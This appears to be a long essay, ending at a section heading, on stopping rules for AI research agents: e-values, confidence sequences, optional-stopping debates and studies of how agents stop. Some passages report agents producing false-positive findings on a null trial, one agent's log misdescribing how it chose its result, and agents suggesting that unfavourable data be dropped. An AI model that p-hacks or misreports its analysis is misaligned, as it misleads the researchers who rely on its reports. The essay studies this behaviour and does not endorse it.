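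*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) reports that Ramdas, Ruf, Larsson and Koolen proved in 2020 that every such method that no other improves on is built from non-negative martingales, the mathematical term for a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Companies use these methods to monitor online experiments, and medical researchers use them in meta-analyses that grow as new trials report. In *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (2026), Farzaneh and Simeone use them to choose settings for trained AI models with fewer labelled examples. A system called POPPER applies them to hypotheses that agents test.

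This freedom reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. After 25 pairs, the fixed-sample test requires an average gain of at least 0.66 points, while the product of e-values reaches 20 only if the average is at least 0.98. Even when checked after every pair, the e-value rule detects a real one-point effect within 25 pairs only about 61% of the time, compared with 80% for the fixed-sample test. With a limit of about 38 pairs, its power is also 80%. Runs on real effects would then average about 22 pairs, but runs on useless changes would use nearly all 38, because the rule has no lower threshold for giving up.

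The guarantee also depends on the agent assuming the right amount of noise. If the standard deviation is 3 points but the agent believes it is 2, each e-value averages 1.17 when a change is useless, and the product tends to grow when it shouldn't. More cautious e-values avoid this assumption but need more data. No formula can correct for an agent adding up its results wrongly, which current agents sometimes do.

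### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is the counterpart of e-values for estimates. It gives an interval after every observation, with a 95% probability that *all* of the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability of containing the true value only at a sample size fixed beforehand. After 25 pairs in the running example, the ordinary interval is the average plus or minus 0.78 points. A confidence sequence tuned to be narrowest at about 25 pairs gives plus or minus 1.21, and one tuned for a longer run would need about 60 pairs to reach 0.78.

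Li and colleagues recomputed two confidence sequences at the moments when their peeking monitor had reported an effect. The first contained zero in all 1,227 cases and the second in 1,226. They then added a real advantage to every hand. With an advantage of 0.1 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), the peeking monitor reported an effect in 97% of entries, and the second sequence confirmed only 1.4% of those reports at the moment of stopping. When that sequence kept running under its own rule, it detected the advantage in 81% of entries, after a median of about 960 hands. With an advantage of 0.2 big blinds, it detected the advantage in every entry, after a median of 173 hands. Most of the monitor's early reports were therefore correct, but the evidence did not yet support them, and the monitor would have produced 61% as many reports if there had been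 no effect.

The second sequence is approximate and becomes exact only with large samples. Used alone on the entries with no effect, it produced false findings in 10.4% of them, twice the intended rate. The first sequence, which relies on a limit to what one hand can win or lose, produced none. But with a limit of 200 big blinds, its interval can't narrow to plus or minus 1 before about 2,950 hands, even if the results barely vary.

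Reducing the noise saved more hands. Li and colleagues corrected each hand's result for the luck of the cards and of the agent's own randomised choices, which typically cut the variance 54-fold. The approximate sequence then needed about 1/74 as many hands to reach a precision of one big blind. If the agent in the running example halved the standard deviation of its noise, perhaps by giving both runs of a pair the same random seed, it would need about a quarter as many pairs under any of these rules.

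### Why early stops exaggerate

Controlling false findings does not make the reported size of an effect accurate. An agent that stops when the evidence looks strong tends to stop just after a lucky streak, and the streak stays in its average. In Wald's test, the total reaches 2.77 after *n* pairs only if the average is at least 0.5 + 11.09/*n*:

| Pairs when the agent declares success | Smallest possible average |
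|---|---|
| 4 | 3.27 points |
| 8 | 1.89 points |
| 16 | 1.19 points |
| 22 | 1.00 points |
| 32 | 0.85 points |

If the true effect is 1 point, an agent that stops before the 23rd pair and concludes that the change helps will have a raw average above 1 point, and the earliest stops overstate the effect most. The agent can avoid much of this overstatement by reporting its expected effect and leaving the raw average in the log. If it considers only two possible effects, 0 and +1, and stops when the probability of +1 is 94%, it should expect a gain of 0.94 points, even if its 8 pairs averaged 1.89.

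Medical researchers have looked for this exaggeration in clinical trials that stopped early because the treatment seemed to work. An earlier review, *Randomized trials stopped early for benefit*, covered 143 such trials. Half had stopped by the time 66 patients had experienced the outcome being studied, and trials with fewer such events reported larger effects. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that stopped early with 424 that addressed the same 63 questions but did not. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. Where the other trials found that a treatment cut risk by 20%, those that stopped early would typically report a cut of 43%. For 39 of the 63 questions, the other trials together showed no significant benefit.

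The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events. Once Bassler and colleagues accounted for the number of events, it made no clear difference whether a trial had used a formal stopping rule. That fits the table above, where the exaggeration occurs even though the test controls its errors correctly.

Berry, Carlin and Connor replied in a letter that early stopping does not cause substantive bias. Two of the three worked for a company that designs such trials, but it is fair to object that the trials that ran to the end are partly the ones that lacked a lucky start, so their average falls somewhat below the truth and widens the gap. When Bassler and colleagues put the early stoppers back into the comparison group, the ratio rose from 0.71 to 0.85. This second figure understates the exaggeration, because the group then includes the exaggerated results. The true exaggeration probably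 lies between the two. For a research agent that declares success after a handful of training runs, the warning about small samples matters more than the exact ratio.

### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Suppose two agents each report the same 16 pairs, with an average of 0.85 points. The first planned to run 16 pairs, while the second kept checking its results and stopped when they looked favorable. A correction for peeking would count the second agent's evidence as weaker, but Bayes' rule gives both agents the same probability of 80%.

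An agent's decision to stop doesn't change the odds that an effect is real, provided it depends only on what the agent has seen. The probability of the whole record is the probability of the results multiplied by the probability that the agent would stop where it did, given those results. The second factor is the same whether or not the effect is real, so it cancels from the odds. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) traces the idea to George Barnard in the late 1940s. It follows from the likelihood principle, which holds that data affect the choice between hypotheses only through how probable each hypothesis makes them. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage argued in 1963 that a researcher may therefore collect data until a point is settled or until time, money or patience runs out. James Berger and Robert Wolpert gave the principle its fullest defence in 1988. *Rejection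 Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that stopping at will is cheating with p-values but harmless with Bayes factors, which measure how far the data shift the odds, so a Bayes factor doesn't mislead readers even if the researcher hides the stopping rule.

Critics find this hard to accept because a researcher could keep sampling until the result they want appears. At a meeting in 1959, the statistician Peter Armitage agreed that the odds do not depend on the stopping rule, but he considered this a flaw. He told Savage that if someone deliberately continued until the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013) quotes him, along with Allan Birnbaum's complaint that likelihoods alone do not control how often people reach wrong conclusions.

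Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld gave conditions in 1996 under which no experiment can lead a Bayesian to a foregone conclusion. Under those conditions, Armitage's researcher can't be certain of succeeding, mainly because an agent's later probability must, on average, equal its present one. If an agent is 50% sure that a change helps and has a chance *r* of ever reaching 94%, then 0.94*r* can't exceed 0.5, so *r* is at most 53%. If the change is useless, the chance is at most 1/16, by the gambler's argument.

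The protection depends on the prior, the probabilities the agent starts with. It can fail for an "improper" prior, which spreads belief evenly over an infinite range and so does not add up to 1. It can also fail for a reader whose prior differs from the agent's. Suppose the agent's prior is a bell curve centred on zero, which gives no probability to an effect of *exactly* zero. If the change does nothing, an agent that can sample forever is certain to reach a moment when it assigns a 97.5% probability to a positive effect. This should worry a reader who thinks that half of all training changes do nothing.

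*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) therefore limits the older claim. Stopping at will is harmless for people who would really bet according to their prior, but it can mislead those who use a default prior for convenience, and it makes any conclusion more sensitive to the prior. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (2017) argues that a Bayesian has reason to care about stopping rules when a decision policy influences how other people with different interests will experiment. For example, if a manager adopts every change that reaches 94%, an agent that earns credit for adoptions has a reason to keep testing useless changes.

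For research agents, the critics have the stronger practical case, because an agent's prior is usually a default that nobody actually believes. But an agent can often satisfy both sides. When the hypothesis under test is a single exact value, as in the running example, the Bayes factor against it is also an e-value. Reporting this number with all of the agent's pairs gives Bayesians the evidence and critics the error rate. Neither use is valid if the agent drops unfavourable pairs.

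### Choosing among analyses

A stopping boundary limits the risk of a false success for only one comparison. An agent that tests 20 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of a false success, will announce at least one success 64% of the time. If it lists the 20 changes in advance, it can correct for this simply by requiring an e-value of 400 for each change instead of 20. This only roughly doubles the average number of pairs needed to detect a real effect, from about 24 to 48. An agent that explores a dataset freely has no such list, because it chooses the outcome, subgroup and statistical model after looking at the data and might have chosen others if the results had been different.

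Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested how much this matters. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. The programme had no effect on anything. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and counted how often the agent led with a significant result:

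| Agent | Reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

The request pushed the agents towards a positive answer, so we shouldn't expect the same rates from a neutral question. Such pressure is realistic, though. At Meta, Daley and colleagues found sessions in which the agent itself recommended removing readings from unfavourable days, and users who asked whether *any* seven-day period was significant.

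Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value by measuring how the agent chooses. An agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the code for the analysis the agent reported, and its p-value, *u*.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, run that code on each, and sort the subsamples by whether the p-value is at most *u* (favourable) or above it.
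3. Restart the agent on subsamples from both groups, with the original instructions, and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Call the rates *a*₁ for favourable subsamples and *a*₀ for the rest.
4. Replace the reported p-value with *u* *a*₁ / (*u* *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) *a*₀).

The p-value stays at *u* if the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, but rises if the agent chooses it more often when the result looks good.

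In one test on real survey data, GPT-6-Luna reported a negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare, with a p-value of 0.0123. When restarted, it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others. Correcting for this difference raises the p-value to about 0.030, which the finding survives. The agent had tried six outcomes and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate", but in its log it described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model", so the log was a poor guide to how it had chosen the finding.

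On the simulated trials, the correction lowered GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%. On data from three published studies, with a fake treatment that could not have had any effect, the rate fell from 97% to 5.9%. The correction also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance. With an effect of 9.6 points, the figures were 87.9% and 99%.

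Agents often try to correct their p-values by counting the tests they ran, but this works badly. Given data from a well-known study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When it was rerun on subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, so the size of the correction depended largely on which run the researcher saw. Across those reruns it reported 129 different analyses. The list of 26 was therefore too incomplete for a valid correction, even though correcting for those 26 was enough to make the finding non-significant. The replay method gave a p-value of 0.053. In the simulated trials, three of the four agents corrected nearly all of their significant findings somewhere in the report, but no agent returned the corrected p-value as its headline result.

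The replay method works only if the agent describes its own analysis accurately and chooses it often enough for the restarts to find it again. The data must also divide into many independent units, as in a survey of thousands of people; 16 pairs of training runs are too few. The method takes hundreds of restarts for one claim, and adding restarts until the corrected p-value looks right would be peeking again. A simpler option for an agent with few and expensive experiments is to explore freely, write down the one comparison it believes in, and then test that comparison only on new pairs.

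## What present agents respond to when they stop

Every rule in the last two sections requires an agent to add up its evidence and act on the total. Current agents often judge a single result well, but most of those tested so far do not use these judgments to decide when to stop, and they usually overestimate their own chances of success.

### How a run ends

An agent usually ends its own run by calling a tool that submits an answer or by replying without a tool call. If it does neither, the harness stops it at a cap. The cap was 25 steps in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), 80 tool calls in *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and 160 turns for a software repair in work by Lin and colleagues.

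In one mode of the system in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, a run ends when the planning component proposes no next step. This may happen because the system has reached the research objective, or because the component failed to generate another step. A second mode has a default limit of 5 iterations, and after each iteration a separate component decides whether to pause for the user. Its reasons for pausing include contradictory findings, evidence that supports several conclusions, and a stable hypothesis with "diminishing returns from additional investigation". These reasons are sensible, and some resemble King's, but the paper benchmarks only the system's data-analysis component, so it provides no evidence that the pauses come at the right time.

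An agent may also stop because it seems to be running out of room in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A long run gradually fills this window. An engineer at Anthropic describes models that start wrapping up when they believe they are near the limit, which developers call "context anxiety". Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that summarising the earlier conversation was not enough, and the engineer had to hand the work to a fresh agent. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do it. *Lost in Context* finds that reasoning models sometimes give up on problems they can solve, partly because they misjudge how many tokens the work will take.

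### Recognising useless results without stopping

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* directly tests what makes agents stop by giving them a search tool that can fail without warning. Each question required facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs and had its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, including those two. The agent had eight actions in which to search, look up a keyword or submit an answer. To make the tool fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions.

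In some runs the tool failed every time. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked at first and failed from the third result onward. An agent that gave up at the first failure would lose questions where the tool was about to recover, but one that never gave up would use its whole budget on a broken tool, even when it could have answered from memory.

The researchers measured three things separately:

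- **Judgments.** They copied the conversation as it stood before each action, asked the copy whether the last result was useful or useless, and discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the run.
- **Beliefs.** On another copy, they asked for the probability of success if the agent kept searching and if it answered immediately.
- **Actions.** They recorded what the agent did next.

The judgments were accurate. Agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. This was not a habit of calling everything useless, because most models called a paragraph with the needed facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first saw it. (Qwen2.5-7B managed only 57%.)

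After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. The rest of the time, they nearly always kept searching until the budget ran out. When forced to answer at that point, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 114 of 284 questions. When not forced, it answered one of them. The three smallest models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered at that point and at most 7% of the time when they continued.

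The agents' stated beliefs don't support the idea that they generally continued because they expected the next search to work. Qwen3-8B did overestimate the value of continuing, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering, and Llama-3.1-8B underestimated it. Llama answered at only 32 of the 595 decision points where its own probabilities favoured answering.

### Comparing stops at the same step

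To find out what an agent's stopping depends on, one could check whether it answers more often after four or five failures than after one or two. But failures pile up as time passes, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action would seem to be responding to them. The researchers therefore compare decisions made at the same step:

Δ is the probability that the agent answers when every result so far was judged useless, minus the probability that it answers when the latest result was judged useless but an earlier one was judged useful.

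Suppose two agents have each seen five results. One judged all five useless, and the other found the second result useful and the next three useless. If both are equally likely to answer, Δ is zero, and their stopping probably depends on elapsed time or the deadline. If the agent that saw only useless results is more likely to answer, Δ is positive, as expected for an agent that gives up on a tool because of a long run of failures.

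In simulations, an agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on the simpler measure and 0 on Δ, while an agent that answered after five useless results in a row scored +0.38 on Δ. An agent that waited for seven useless results also scored 0 on Δ because its budget ran out first, so a score of 0 could mean that an agent would have stopped after more useless results than its budget allowed. That explanation does not fit two of the small models, which had the same chance to answer with a budget of 16 actions. With the tool failing throughout, Llama-3.1-8B answered on 16 of 300 questions and Qwen3-8B on 13.

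A negative Δ is harder to interpret, because an agent that already has a useful result has a good reason to answer. A statistical model separated the effect of having a useful result from the effect of useless judgments. Each additional useless judgment lowered the small models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, when it should have raised that chance.

### What the prompt changed

The researchers then tried telling the agents more. One prompt gave them permission to answer from memory. Another added the eight-action limit, a countdown and a warning that unanswered questions counted as wrong. A third stated the rule itself, which was to answer after five useless results in a row. A fourth added to the budget a price of 0.05 points per call, with 1 point for a correct answer. In a further condition, the agent saw a running count of its own useless judgments and had to write down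 whether it would continue. The table gives Δ for each:

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Rule stated | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
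| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission to stop made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but indiscriminately. On 55% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result. Stating the budget made the small models wait for the deadline, and with a failing tool they gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last permitted action. Doubling the budget moved these answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. The agents made about twice as many calls and were no more successful.

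Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed the stated rule, and only in part. With a price per call, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question whatever the evidence, yet its average success across all the failure patterns rose from 50% to 66%, above the 60% it reached when the harness enforced the rule. An agent can therefore score well without stopping on its evidence, at least when a wrong answer is penalized no more than a missing one. In research, however, a confident wrong conclusion is usually worse than an admission that the question is still open.

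Letting the model reason at length before acting did not help much either. When its tool kept failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions in reasoning mode, compared with 11% without it. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions.

### Letting the harness apply the rule

The enforced rule uses the same judgments, but after five "useless" judgments in a row, the harness removes the search tools for one turn, so the agent can only answer. This makes Δ positive by design. Average success is better evidence, and it rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. With a doubled budget, most models answered at the same action as before.

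The rule did better than a version that received "useless" signals equally often but at random steps, so the agents' judgments helped. But a crude detector that counted words shared between the question and the result worked about as well. Unrelated paragraphs are easy to spot, and a research agent would need a much better judge to recognise a flawed experiment.

The enforced rule was not always the most successful option either. Telling Qwen2.5-7B its budget raised its success rate from 19% to 33%, while the rule raised it only to 24%, because the model's main fault was answering too early. Using both raised it to 38%. The number of calls matters more for a research agent than in these tests. With 16 actions and a failing tool, small models that knew their budget made 7 to 11 more calls than those under the rule. Those extra calls would be expensive if each were a pair of training runs.

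Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. It was the only model that, without help, answered more often after a longer run of failures at the same step, by 12 percentage points. For this model, the comparison had to be based on when the tool had actually failed, because the model's judgments were not all saved. It still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions that triggered the enforced rule, compared with 282 of 284 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Enforcing the rule raised its success rate with a dead tool from 40% to 51%, but the gain across all conditions was too small to be sure of with 100 questions.

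So more capable models may learn to do this unaided, and the newest model tested was already far better at it than the small ones. The experiment also differed from real research. The knowledge bases were tiny, the researchers simulated the failures, and most of the controls ran on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The threshold of five suited tools that recovered after at most three failures. When the tool recovered only after five failures, the rule lowered success by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. Anyone who drops a line of experiments after a fixed number of failures takes the same risk, without knowing when, or whether, the experiments would have started to work.

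The test was easier than research in one respect, because each result was clearly useful or useless. In the running example, a pair that differs by 0.6 points is very slightly encouraging, and the agent has to combine many such results correctly to decide when to stop. An agent that can't act on five clear failures is unlikely to do this well.

### Foreseeing failure

A harness could also stop a run when the agent predicts that it will fail. When Lin and colleagues stopped their replayed runs at the model's first "impossible", the savings and the false alarms varied a good deal by model:

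| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | False alarms per check on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 37% | 2.2% |

Gemini saved more tokens than Claude Sonnet with fewer false alarms, so greater savings do not always mean more false alarms. However, the last column counts individual checks, and a single false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded. Checking after every turn gives the model many chances to raise one, which is the same problem as peeking. The savings also leave out the tokens used by the checks.

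Skill at a task only weakly predicted skill at forecasting it, with a correlation of about 0.35 across models and tasks. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On a given task, weaker models tended to be more optimistic. This makes the forecasts less useful, because weak models fail most often and would benefit most from an early warning.

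### What overconfidence does to a stopping rule

Overconfidence affects when an agent stops as well as how it words its report. Suppose an agent runs Wald's test on the running example but counts every pair twice, perhaps because it reads each result in the training log and again in its own summary. It still declares success when its total reaches +2.77 and drops the change at −1.56. But its total is always double the true one, so it stops when the true total is only +1.39 or −0.78.

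At the upper line, the data should be 16 times as probable under a real improvement as under a useless change. They are now only 4 times as probable (the square root of 16). At the lower line, the ratio should be 0.21 and is now 0.46. If *A* is the ratio at the upper line and *B* the ratio at the lower one, Wald's approximations for the error rates are

false successes = (1 − *B*)/(*A* − *B*) = 0.54/3.54 ≈ 15%,

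missed improvements = *B*(*A* − 1)/(*A* − *B*) = 1.38/3.54 ≈ 39%.

| | Each pair counted once | Each pair counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| False successes | 5% | 15% |
| Missed improvements | 20% | 39% |
| Average pairs if the effect is real | 15 | 4 |
| Average pairs if it is not | 11 | 4 |

Allowing for overshoot makes the figures less extreme, but false successes still rise from 4% to 13% and misses from 15% to 30%. The agent stops far too early, whether it concludes that a change works or that it doesn't, yet from its own records it would appear to have followed the rule exactly. When it declares success, it reports 94% confidence, but only about 80% of those changes are real.

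This fault is easy to repair once someone has measured it. If the agent always counts twice, the harness can double both lines and recover the original test. This kind of repair works whenever confidence is too high by a consistent amount, but it can't help if the agent is just as confident in runs that will fail as in runs that will succeed. Studies therefore measure both calibration and discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of run apart. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 50%.

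### How well agents predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then asked another copy of the same model to review each patch and estimate the chance that it was correct. Li and colleagues asked five open models for their confidence at every step of long web searches and expert-level questions. The agents were badly overconfident in both studies:

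| Agent and moment of asking | Average confidence | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, finished patch | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, finished patch | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, finished patch | 61% | 27% | 55% |
| Five open models, halfway through a search | 77% | 31% | 60% |
| Five open models, end of a search | 65% | 31% | 85% |

Only the last row shows a signal strong enough to be very useful. At the end of a search, the open models were still far too confident but could usually distinguish good answers from bad ones. The patch reviewers mostly couldn't, perhaps because they could read the code but not run it, and a wrong patch can look sensible. Judging a research conclusion seems more like reviewing a patch than judging a search answer, because the agent can't recognise a correct conclusion when it reaches one.

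Asking the reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence in good and bad patches by almost the same amount, and a simple statistical correction achieved better calibration. But a correction can't make scores better at separating good patches from bad ones. With an AUROC of 58%, corrected scores would have to stay close to 35% for nearly every patch, so they would be calibrated but of little use for deciding which patches need more work. For Gemini and Claude, the search for bugs lowered confidence more on bad patches than on good ones, though with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance.

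An agent's confidence is hardest to use as a stopping signal in the middle of a run. Kaddour and colleagues found that Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so a harness that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have ended both kinds. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found the opposite trend on an easier set of software repairs, where Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. The two studies differed in their models, tasks and ways of asking for confidence, but in both, Claude's ability to tell success from failure got worse as the run went on.

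Li and colleagues suggest that the signal is weak in web searches because agents often abandon one search direction for another. On one benchmark, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. Confidence at step 5 may therefore concern an approach that the agent has dropped by step 10. After the last change of direction, confidence became steadily more informative. On command-line tasks, where early actions alter files and are harder to abandon, AUROC was already 66% to 78% at the halfway point. A research agent that tries one hypothesis after another is probably more like the web-search agents, so its early confidence deserves little weight.

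Agents that seem to foresee their own failure may partly be recognizing hard tasks. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to predict the outcome of its runs, which raised AUROC on recorded runs from near 50% to between 68% and 85%. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat it on two of the three tasks. In live runs, the trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which is what an agent must do to decide whether to continue. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead trains a simple, separate model on features of the whole trajectory. This gave better estimates than existing methods on eight benchmarks, but it can't be used to decide when to end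 a run because it needs the whole trajectory.

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their estimates. They offered each model a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, chosen so that the model could complete about half of them. The model stated its probability of success on each contract, then accepted or declined it. The decisions were roughly rational given the stated probabilities, but those probabilities were too high. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models, earned more after experiencing failures, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts and only slightly because they chose better ones.

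This seems to conflict with *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, where actions did not follow beliefs. One difference is that the contract required a decision each time, while a searching agent had to raise the question of stopping itself. That can't be the whole explanation, because the small models still ignored their evidence when the researchers showed them a running count and asked them to decide. The contract models were also mostly larger, and a single yes-or-no bet is simpler than a judgment about accumulated failures. It is therefore worth trying a harness that regularly prompts a capable model to choose between continuing and stopping, though the quality of its choices will be limited by the quality of its estimates.

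### Internal states that settle early

If an agent's statements are unreliable, its internal workings might show when it has decided. Mehta and Datta looked for this in the hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. They ran the agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the hidden states across runs at the same step. When the states at step 4 were more similar, the lengths of the runs tended to vary less (a correlation of −0.35). Runs averaged about 12 steps, so the agents' behaviour seemed to settle well before the end. The pattern also appeared in two other models and on a second set of questions.

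The correlation does not show that the agents settled too early, despite the paper's title. Runs that retrieve the same documents will have similar hidden states, and the correlation almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for the overlap in retrieved text. It was also absent on hard questions (−0.02), where committing early would do the most damage. The design compares separate runs at one moment, so it can't show whether any single run ignored evidence that should have changed what it did next.

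The measure seems to detect stability. Given three partial runs of the same question, a monitor could predict, with an AUROC of 81%, whether the agent's behaviour would vary. But hidden states were about as similar for questions the agent consistently got wrong as for those it got right. A harness that ended runs once their states had converged would end many of them with wrong answers.

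## Ending an inquiry too early

Most of the tests in the previous section were short, involving a few searches or one software repair. On research tasks that last hours or days, agents often drop good ideas after one weak experiment, settle for an easier question, or finish with much of their budget unused.

### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on questions whose answers nobody could look up. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then review the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

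They took two research questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The first was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for spreadsheet-like data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a harness that runs models from different developers, with the six days and $3,000 of model credit described earlier.

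The authors rejected both results, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. The agents had coped with the engineering, repairing rented computers that kept crashing and running hundreds of experiments. The reviewers also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own. But both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

The personality agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and comparing three methods. It tried the first, saw some basic positive results, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after 5 hours. It aimed to show that training a trait into a model also changes behaviour the training did not cover. One early test found no such effect, so the agent dropped that claim and used far more computing time to confirm the negative result on models of several sizes.

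The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents started with their boldest hypothesis and tested it on small, hand-made or artificial data, so each hasty rejection left them with a weaker idea than the one before.

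Both agents spent less than half of their model credit, and the detector agent left 59% of it unspent, about $1,770. Each could request reviews from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. At the original deadline, they submitted drafts that their own reviews rated "Weak Reject", with a list of what they would do if they had more time. The researchers gave them another 24 hours, which the six days include, but neither agent changed its basic approach.

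After seeing agents commit too early in pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues added a gate that stopped the agent from writing its paper during the first 48 hours unless a subagent (another copy of the model, started for a single job) rated the exploration as sufficient. The gate did not work. Even without the subagent exception, it would only have delayed the writing, and an agent can settle on its conclusion long before it writes anything.

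The design may have encouraged one of the faults. Because the agents had to produce a paper, an agent with inconclusive evidence had a reason to present it as a negative finding.

### Objections to the study

Two papers are a very small sample, and the study had only five runs, two of which were pilots. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both limits but reply that the papers were unambiguously poor, and they have published the reviews so that others can judge. Blind review can also be inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

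The agents' own reviewer had no rival method to defend, and it made many of the same criticisms. For example, it wrote that in the detector paper "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage". Its agreement is useful support, but it rejected every draft it saw, so it is unclear whether it would have recognised a good one.

The researchers' expectations might also have influenced what they found. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study they helped lead, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI and that this could influence their work. They recruited collaborators with other views and surveyed twelve of them before the runs. Ten expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

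The most serious objection is that the harness may be at fault. A reader of the essay argued that tracking a budget, deciding when to stop exploring and judging when work is good enough may all depend on the harness as much as on the model. A bug in OpenClaw also forced restarts that lost some of the agent's context, 14 times in the detector run and 5 in the personality run. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the two runs failed in similar ways despite this difference.

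They also repeated the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This time, an outer loop restarted the agent if it stopped with budget left. The agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It had spent most of the money moving between hypotheses and began larger tests of one candidate only when little was left. It found a dataset with real shifts over time or place, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But its experiments were still too small, and it too reported a negative result.

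The repeat makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone caused the failures. But it was a single run that changed both the model and the harness, so it can't separate their effects. It does show that an agent can spend its whole budget and still drop ideas on weak evidence.

### What a few runs can rule out

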